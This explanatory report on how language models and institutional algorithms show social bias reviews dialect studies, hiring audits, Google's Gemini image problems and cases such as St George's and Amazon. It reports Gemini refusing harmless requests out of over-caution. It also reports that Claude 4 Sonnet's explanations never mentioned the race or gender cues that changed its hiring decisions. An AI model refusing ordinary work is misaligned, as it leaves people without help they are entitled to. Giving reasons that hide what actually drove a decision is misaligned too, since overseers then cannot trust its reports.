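This comparison used one pair of models, with nine prompts for each, so it could have missed a small improvement in the covert answers. But larger models similarly had weaker overt stereotypes and stronger covert ones, even though they were better at predicting text in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who build feedback datasets know about open racism and include examples of it, but include no examples that teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

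### Newer models and other dialects

All 12 models are now old. The most recent is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and most are small models from before ChatGPT. The original method is also hard to repeat on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, so later researchers usually ask for ratings or choices instead.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. When rating tweets one at a time, they gave the standard version better ratings on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps were largest for traits such as articulation and incoherence, which concern the writing more than the writer's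 character, and smallest for determination.

The gaps mostly grew when a model was shown both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase. The design may also overstate the gaps that occur in practice, because the two tweets have the same meaning and differ almost only in dialect. Two real job applicants would differ in many other ways.

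Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gaps even larger. They present this as contradicting the earlier work, but the two results are compatible because the studies named different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and supplied no tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and included the tweet. A model could have learned to write politely about Black people and still rate a text as unsophisticated when told that it is in a dialect.

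One possible remedy is to train a model to give both versions the same scores. When Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama, the training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but had mixed effects when it rated them side by side.

Dialects outside the United States produce similar results. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), GPT-5 Mini linked dialect speakers with "uneducated" almost as strongly as the scale allowed, whether the prompt named the dialect or only used it. Within each model family, larger models were generally more biased. The models also shared a favourable stereotype of dialect speakers as friendly, so a forecast of only negative stereotypes would have been wrong.

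The most recent test concerns Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to assign each word in a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. A score of 1 means the model always followed the expected pattern, and 0 means it had no leaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

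Here too, naming the language varieties and the groups increased the bias, raising scores by 0.36 on average, perhaps because the test measures an association many people would consider descriptive. Straattaal did arise among migrants and their children, so linking its words to Mohamed is partly accurate and isn't in itself an insult. But in a separate rating task, the same models mostly linked Straattaal with a lower social class, typically by more than 40 points on a 100-point scale. People's ratings showed a similar difference of 36 points.

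### Is a covert answer an unconscious one?

Researchers often describe the results of word-sorting tests as "implicit bias", a term psychologists use for automatic associations. Oldenhof and colleagues checked whether the label fits by giving the same task to 40 people. In 100 of 160 completed tests, the participants assigned every word according to the stereotype. They had probably noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule. A model could be doing something similar, so an indirect question doesn't guarantee an automatic answer.

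The models in that study ran with little or no reasoning, meaning the working that many current models write out before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning changes the scores. They used a similar word-sorting task for 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
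|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for Claude and for the OpenAI pair, but made almost no difference to the others. The OpenAI figures compare two separate models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Claude's result is stronger evidence of reasoning's effect because the researchers only switched a setting.

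Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to appear near words for bad things, such as "damage". Reasoning did not weaken those associations, as it should have if it made models rely less on word patterns in general. The models that improved may instead have recognised a sensitive topic and balanced their answers, which would help less in a task where the topic is harder to recognise. Reasoning had the least effect on stereotypes about skin tone and weight, whose key words ("dark", "light", "fat", "thin") have many uses that don't concern people.

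### Counting the words of reasoning

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure how many tokens a model uses to reason, in place of reaction time, rather than what it answers. They told each model to follow a rule, such as putting men with "career" and women with "family", and then asked it to categorise a name such as Steve. In a second condition, they reversed the rule. They ran ten such tests, with 20 wordings of the request, on five models.

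Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens in most tests when the rule went against the stereotype. In one example, categorising Steve took 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. OpenAI's interface reported o3-mini's tokens only in multiples of 64, so small differences for that model are unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests about race and gender, but followed the same pattern as the other models in three tests on less sensitive subjects. Lee and Lai think its safety training made it use more tokens on the stereotypical rules.

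Claude's result shows a problem with using token counts to measure bias. A model may write more because a pairing is unexpected or because it has learned to be careful with that pairing, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. A score near zero could have meant that Claude had no association or that the two effects had cancelled out.

Reasoning can also run long for a more general reason. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form an early guess about an answer and reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. If so, the extra tokens for "Steve belongs with family" are reasonable evidence that the model's early guess was different, which is what one would predict from its training text, but poor evidence that it would treat Steve, or a woman with a career, unfairly. Lee and Lai's tests also included flowers and insects,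 where a strong expectation harms nobody.

### Compliments that form an old pattern

Some historical stereotypes are hard to detect because each part sounds like praise. Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman studied one in *From Myth to Model* (2026), which The Times of Israel described in *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate 252 names for Jewish and non-Jewish Americans, such as Noah Weiss and Tyler Johnson, and write a 100-word biography for each. They then removed the names and any mention of religion and asked GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and 378 people to rate the characters.

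The raters found the Jewish characters more intelligent, confident and efficient, but less warm and likable. They also rated the characters as more privileged, dominant and oppressive. In the stereotype content model, groups seen as high in competence and low in warmth are envied. A filter for insults would probably have removed little from the biographies.

The prompt may have strengthened the pattern. According to The Jerusalem Post, it asked the model to imagine being a novelist who is good at choosing names that suit a character's traits, which encourages it to match names to personalities. The biographies also still mentioned jobs and places of residence, so part of the difference in competence could come from the professions the model chose.

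Gilead and Gutman then turned the traits into character profiles and asked for famous fictional characters who matched them. The answers included Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* and Walter White from *Breaking Bad*. The researchers call these characters master manipulators and connect the answers with the old propaganda image of Jews as secret puppet masters. Finally, they told three models that they were researching prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with such traits. All three models named Jews.

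These later steps are weaker evidence than the ratings. Any profile of a brilliant, cold and dominant person might bring Corleone to mind, and a model questioned about prejudice can recall a stereotype without applying it to anyone. The biographies are more informative because the model wrote them without being asked for a stereotype. They suggest that forecasters should test for combinations of traits as well as hostile words.

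### Stories in ten languages

The broadest test of recent models is *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026). They had 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified only one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion. The researchers then used other models to record what each story had added. The test is partly overt and partly covert, since the prompt names one characteristic and the researchers measure which others appear with it.

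They kept an association only if the added trait was at least twice as common as in the stories overall. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which of these associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced some that did, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Le Jeune and colleagues list these among them:

| The prompt specified | The story added | Models (of 23) | Times as common as overall |
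|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | A job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 |
| A job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| Jewish | A job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
| An administrative job | Woman | 6 | 2.4 |

Direct tests would not have predicted these results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of bias, and still produced harmful associations in its stories.

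However, the rule that a trait must be twice as common misses many gender stereotypes. GPT-5.4 made 60% of its main characters women, and no group of stories can have twice that share, because it would be 120%. The low count for women in administrative jobs therefore doesn't show that the stereotype is rare.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The models linked rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations. Shared culture seems a better explanation for this than grammar, because Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two. A few associations, such as one linking women with administrative work, appeared in all ten languages.

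Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models take on the biases most prominent in the language of the prompt, probably from training text in that language, which the researchers did not examine. The setting may account for part of the difference, since a story in Hindi usually takes place in India, where literacy and religion differ from those in France. The British panel could also have missed insults that only local readers would recognise. But the results give forecasters a reason to consult the history of each language separately, because someone who knew only the American record would have missed many of the associations.

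An earlier multilingual study, *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025), reports much higher figures, largely because of how it prompted the models. It found that models linked Arabs with terrorism and religion in at least 95% of responses. The prompts told the model to write a debate between a "modern" group and a "stereotyped" one, choosing both from a short list, so a model that followed the instructions had to assign the stereotype to some group. The choice of Arabs is informative, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how often a model would make the connection unprompted.

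### From an association to a frequency

Researchers chose every prompt in these tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive biased output. A large ratio can also describe a rare event. If 0.5% of stories had a Jewish main character, a rate 8.8 times as high among stories about finance would still be only 4.4%. Almost all users who asked for a story about a banker would get a character who wasn't identified as Jewish, and only someone who collected thousands of stories would see the pattern.

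For dialect, the frequency also depends on how people write to chatbots. Someone who tweets in African American English may switch to standard English for a chatbot, and most requests don't ask for a judgement of the writer's character. Estimating exposure would take a sample of real conversations labelled for dialect and type of request, which mainly the companies that run the chatbots could provide. The risk is easier to foresee in automated screening. An employer that used a model to assess applicants' social media posts would regularly give it informal text in several dialects and ask it to judge the writers' character.

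## Decision experiments in which history predicts the wrong direction

The simplest forecast from history is that models will disfavour the groups that people disfavoured in the past. Hiring is a good place to test this because researchers have measured human discrimination there for decades. In correspondence experiments, they send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of identity, usually the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did this in Boston and Chicago and reported that White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment with over 83,000 applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. It also cites a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and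 ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

The same method works on a language model, and a researcher can easily swap names on thousands of résumés. These models learned mainly from general text, unlike Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which the company built for hiring.

### White names in a résumé search

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, got the result that history would predict. The three models they tested turn a whole document into a list of numbers, as a word embedding does for a word, and don't generate text. A search program then ranks résumés by how similar their lists are to the job advertisement's list. The researchers put names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 advertisements in nine occupations, and kept the most similar 10% for each advertisement.

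White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests for race, and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the tests for gender, and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in every test.

But the race result depended on how common the names were. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in the Dolma corpus as the Black men's names. When they used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the results favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

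Applicants with White-sounding names tend to have more common names, so an employer using these models could get the first result. The second result suggests that much of the disadvantage came from having a rare name, not from unpleasant things people had written about Black applicants. Someone who searched the corpus for hostile words near "Black" would have predicted the right direction for the wrong reason, and would have been wrong about Black applicants with common names.

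Rarity doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. The Black women's names were about as common as the Black men's but had an advantage over them in 66.7% of tests and a disadvantage in 14.8%.

Occupational history predicted the results poorly. Only three tests favoured women's names, and one of those was for engineering jobs, where about 15% of American workers are women. Shortening each résumé to a name and a job title raised the share of gender tests with a significant gap from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women.

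### Chat models that favour women

Chat models have mostly given different results. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with qualifications and names assigned at random. All five scored women higher than equally qualified men, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

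The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If we average men and women together, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below White ones. A test that varied race alone could therefore have missed both the advantage for Black women and the disadvantage for Black men.

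These differences are small, but they matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, covering men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. They then asked models for a hiring rating from 1 to 5. The models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. According to the study's supplement, which lists 11 models, the differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes if the employer accepted only the highest ratings.

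The school district had a diverse student population, which might have made minority teachers look like a better fit. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), tested this with GPT-3.5 by substituting the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern remained, as it did when the researchers left out the interview transcripts or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

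*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) is the largest comparison of gender bias across models. Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. He showed each pair twice, swapping the man's and woman's names, so the content of the CVs couldn't favour either sex. In 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women.

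Men aren't at a disadvantage in every model or industry. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry, and the effect was strongest in healthcare. That fits the old association between women and caring work, so history may still help predict where a preference for women is largest.

Some models also favour men. *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men* tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job advertisements. When asked to choose between equally qualified men and women, the models chose women less often, especially for the better-paid jobs.

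### Newer models and a sign reversal

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the human experiments more closely. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented profiles. The two profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. For each profile, the model gave a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview.

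Most pairs got the same answer twice, so the gap comes from the few that didn't:

$$\text{race gap} = \frac{\text{pairs where only the White candidate got a yes} - \text{pairs where only the Black candidate did}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For GPT-3.5, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, almost the same as the 2.1 points in the experiment with human employers. No later model significantly favoured White names. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

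| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. Some of the smallest gaps, including the race gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

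Gao and colleagues interpret the change as a reversal between generations of models. The later results support this for race, since they cover eight companies, but the starting point is a single model. And GPT-3.5 itself gave different answers in different studies:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 produced | Gender favoured | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Women | Black women above White women, Black men below White men |
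| Gaebler and colleagues | A hiring rating from 1 to 5 | Women | Minority candidates slightly favoured |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | Men | White names favoured |

The studies used different résumés, names and prompts, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement. But the model's age can't be the only explanation. Gao and colleagues might have found a smaller reversal, or none, if they had asked for scores.

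The null result for GPT-5.4 mini looks encouraging but may not hold in a real hiring system, because the profiles contained little beyond education and work history and the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning.

### What a realistic prompt changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much a prompt's context can affect hiring decisions. When a simple prompt told models to screen candidates without bias, race and gender gaps almost disappeared. Karvonen and Marks then kept that instruction but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's race gap, for instance, rose from 2 points to 11.

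The details interacted in unexpected ways. With the description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the place of Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

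The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from Meta's page, which had been a plausible explanation for it. But their tests included instructions against discrimination, which might themselves have prompted the models to compensate. Gaebler and colleagues found little change when they added such an instruction for GPT-3.5, though in a different setting.

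Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

They got further by changing the models' internal values. They first compared a model's average activity for text about Black and White candidates, which gave them a direction *u* that separated the two. While the model read a résumé, they moved each internal list of numbers *v* along that direction until it reached *b*, the midpoint between the groups:

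$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the Black average were 3 and the White average 1, for example, every résumé would be set to 2. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points, usually below 1, so most of the effect must have come through the models' internal representation of race and gender. This doesn't explain why the models came to favour Black and female candidates.

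### Choosing, rating and setting pay

Studies disagree partly because some show a model one candidate at a time and others show it two. When Rozado had the same 22 models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10, women still scored slightly higher, but the difference was negligible. When a model has to choose between two similar CVs, even a very weak preference can frequently decide the outcome. Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison mostly increased the bias against African American English, so comparison seems to strengthen a preference whichever group it favors.

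The direction of the bias also depends on the decision being made. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. In every combination of model and assigned role, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions.

The men's and women's versions also used different descriptions, so part of the gap could come from adjectives such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Keita and colleagues checked this on 300 résumés by varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, and where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly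 a third to three-fifths of the gap.

GPT-4o mini was one of the models that estimated higher salaries for men, by $899 on average when acting as a regular recruiter. It was also among the 22 models Rozado tested, all of which chose women more often. An employer that used it both to choose candidates and to set salaries might therefore interview more women but offer them lower salaries than men. We can't be sure of this because the two studies used different résumés, but a forecast that a model "favours women in hiring" would be too broad.

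In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played various job seekers and rated their interest in an advertisement. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary wording, Black job seekers had the lowest scores, at about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. These scores might reflect a stereotype or a reasonable guess that such wording would put Black job seekers off, but they don't show that a model would reject them.

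### How far the other explanations go

Post-training is the most popular explanation for the reversals. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to correct bias caused them, and Gao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the order in which companies released the models. Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would give the same résumés to one model before and after each stage of post-training, as Gadhia and colleagues did with stories. They found that post-training made characters of unspecified sex much more likely to be women, which makes the explanation more plausible, but writing a story is a different task from choosing an employee.

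Training a model for conversation could also change the outcome. Wilson and Caliskan's search models all descend from Mistral 7B, and Gaebler and colleagues tested a chat version of that model. The Mistral chat models showed smaller race gaps than the other models in that study, and they lacked the search models' strong preference for White names. The comparison is loose, though, because one study measured the similarity of documents and the other asked for ratings.

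Researchers have tested more directly whether the way an application signals identity matters. Rozado found that adding "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" to the CVs increased the preference for women. Gaebler and colleagues found that their choice of names within each group made little difference, so their result doesn't depend on one or two unusual names. Neither finding removes Wilson and Caliskan's problem, since one group's names can still be rarer overall than another's.

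Comparing a named résumé with a nameless one can also mislead. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or White person. Comparing only Black names with the nameless version would have shown a penalty for Black applicants, but not that White applicants were also penalized.

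Removing names from an application doesn't hide the candidate's race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues could predict both about as well after removing names, pronouns and colleges as they could from the original applications. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés but mentioned membership of an alumni network, either for a historically Black institution such as Howard University or for a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The open models they tested favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions.

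Models penalised the dialect but rewarded the historically Black college, although both are indirect cues to race. Whether a cue is overt or covert therefore can't by itself determine the direction of the bias. Models may treat attending a college as an achievement and non-standard grammar as poor writing, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

### The Gemini images

Google attributed the problems with its 2024 image feature to a correction. It had launched the feature, which generated pictures of people in its Gemini app, at the start of February. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that users soon objected to historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

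In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, since users around the world might want variety when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

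Raghavan says the two problems made the model "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others". The post doesn't describe the tuning in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, and Google had an interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake. But his account is specific and fits both kinds of complaint. It is better evidence of overcorrection than the hiring studies, because Google knew what it had changed.

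Knowing about the correction would have helped predict that the model would draw a Black Nazi, while old pictures of soldiers would not. A rule that varies people's appearance in every picture will fail whenever the request already implies who should be in it. The correction applied a reasonable default to a request it didn't suit, without changing what the model had learned about German history.

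### Biases that don't come from history

Some preferences in these experiments have no obvious connection to how people have treated any group. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models slightly preferred A. The men were always A in that test, so this preference could be mistaken for a bias towards men. Once he assigned the labels evenly, the models chose men and women equally often.

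These habits could still harm a group. If an employer's software listed applicants alphabetically, a preference for the first candidate would favour people whose surnames begin with A, and surnames aren't spread evenly across ethnic groups.

A system could also form a new stereotype from its own decisions. Suppose an automated recruiter hires from two equally able groups, and each new employee has a 60% chance of doing well. It hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the better success rate so far. There is a 48% chance that one of the first two employees does well and the other badly (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In that case the recruiter never hires from the unlucky group again, because that group's success rate stays at zero and the other's can't fall to zero.

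The recruiter began with no prejudice, and its records would appear to justify the preference. Chance determines which group loses, so nobody could predict it from an archive. The psychologists Bai, Griffiths and Fiske argued in 2024 that stereotypes can arise in people when trying unfamiliar options risks a worse result, which is the same basic problem. Occasionally hiring from the neglected group would correct the error, but an employer would have to accept some choices that seemed worse.

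Language models have already learned human stereotypes from their training data, which makes it harder to tell whether a stereotype came from experience. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) concerns stereotypes that emerge among interacting language-model agents. To show that such a stereotype came from experience alone, an experiment would need invented groups with neutral names and equal ability. If the preferred group then changed from run to run, associations from training data would be an unlikely cause.

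### Predicting the group and predicting the direction

Race and gender affected the outcome in most of these experiments. This gives some support for using history to choose which groups to test, but the support is limited because the researchers chose those groups for their history. They would also need to compare groups with no record of discrimination between them, because models that react to a letter or a position in a list might react to those groups too.

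Forecasts about narrower groups sometimes did better. Black men came last both in Wilson and Caliskan's search and in GPT-3.5's scores in the study by An and colleagues, as they often do in human hiring, although Black women's results differed greatly between the two studies. Most of the racial gaps are averaged over men and women, so they could hide the same pattern.

The simple forecast often got the direction of the gap wrong. In the phone-interview test by Gao and colleagues, it was right about race for one model out of 14 and wrong for nine, while the other four showed no clear gap. For gender, it was right for one model out of 13 and wrong for ten. Yet it was right about salaries in every combination that Keita and colleagues tested. A developer can use history to choose the groups for a paired test, but should look for a gap in either direction and repeat the test for each decision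 the model will make.

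## Systems built on institutional records

Most of the models in the hiring experiments had learned from general text, and history often predicted the direction of their bias incorrectly. History is a more direct guide to systems that learn from an organisation's own files, because those files often contain past decisions of the kind the system will take over.

Institutional records typically have one row for each applicant, arrest or patient. Developers choose one column as the label, the answer that the system learns to give, such as "invited to interview" or "arrested again within two years". If the staff who filled in that column were prejudiced, a system that matches it perfectly will reproduce their prejudice. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this, because it checks the system against the same column.

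Files also omit whatever the organisation never dealt with. A hospital has no record of an illness if the patient couldn't get an appointment, and the police have no record of an offence that nobody saw or reported.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, and 10% of the residents in each commit an offence in a year. The police patrol the first district more heavily and record 40% of its offences, compared with 20% in the second. Their files then list 400 offenders in the first district and 200 in the second. A system trained on these files will rate the first district as twice as risky.

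What happens next depends on how the police use the prediction. Assume that the share of offences they record is proportional to the number of patrols. If they divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first district keeps two-thirds of them, and next year's files again show 4% against 2%. The error persists but doesn't grow. If they instead move a quarter of the second district's patrols to the first each year, the gap widens:

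| | Recorded in the first district | Recorded in the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| After one move | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| After two moves | 4.9% | 1.1% | 4.3 |
| After three moves | 5.2% | 0.8% | 6.1 |

The residents behave the same way throughout. Dividing the patrols equally would bring the files to the correct figure of 3% for each district within a year, but a department that trusted its files would see no reason to try it.

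Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is measured with bias, which they call "label bias", giving a model more information can make it worse. Suppose two people, one from each district, each have two recorded offences. Those records suggest about five actual offences in the first district and ten in the second, so the person from the first has probably offended less. But if past behaviour is only a partial guide to the future, that person is still more likely to have another offence recorded, because the first district has more police. A model given the district will therefore predict the next record better but rank the two people's actual risk in the wrong order.

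Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Developers can rarely check the second correlation. The researchers had rearrest data for 25,918 felony cases in an American county, but they had to simulate the offences themselves because no file records them.

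### St George's Hospital Medical School

An early case was a program, built without machine learning, that did the first screening of applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) explained in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

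The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 would be roughly one in eight of the interviews it gave each year.

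Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias the school already had. The program's close agreement with the panel made it look ready for use, but was also a sign that it had copied the panel's prejudice.

Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the commission in December 1986. According to Hansard (1988), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

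About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Nobody could tell from these figures which school treated applicants more fairly, because neither school knew how many people from minorities had applied. A program is easier to inspect than a panel's unwritten habits, so other schools may have discriminated as much without anyone proving it.

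### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon started building programs to score job applicants in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing code. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

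The story doesn't specify the label the models were trained on, so two mechanisms are possible. If the models learned which applicants Amazon had hired, they may have copied biased decisions. If they only learned what a typical past applicant looked like, they could have penalised "women's" because few résumés contained it, even if no recruiter was prejudiced. The résumé search models penalised rare names in a similar way.

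Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but this couldn't guarantee that they wouldn't penalize others. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is therefore better evidence that a model learned a bias than that any applicant lost a job because of it. One source said Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said a new team was trying automated screening again with a focus on diversity.

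### Drug policing in Oakland

Lum and Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), examined the policing problem with real records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

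Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the Oakland records. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict the next day's crime in each square of a grid. They counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra policing during 2011. Black residents would have faced the extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

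PredPol said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", according to The Markup (2021). The Oakland result is a good reason to doubt this, because location can stand in for race, as surnames did at St George's.

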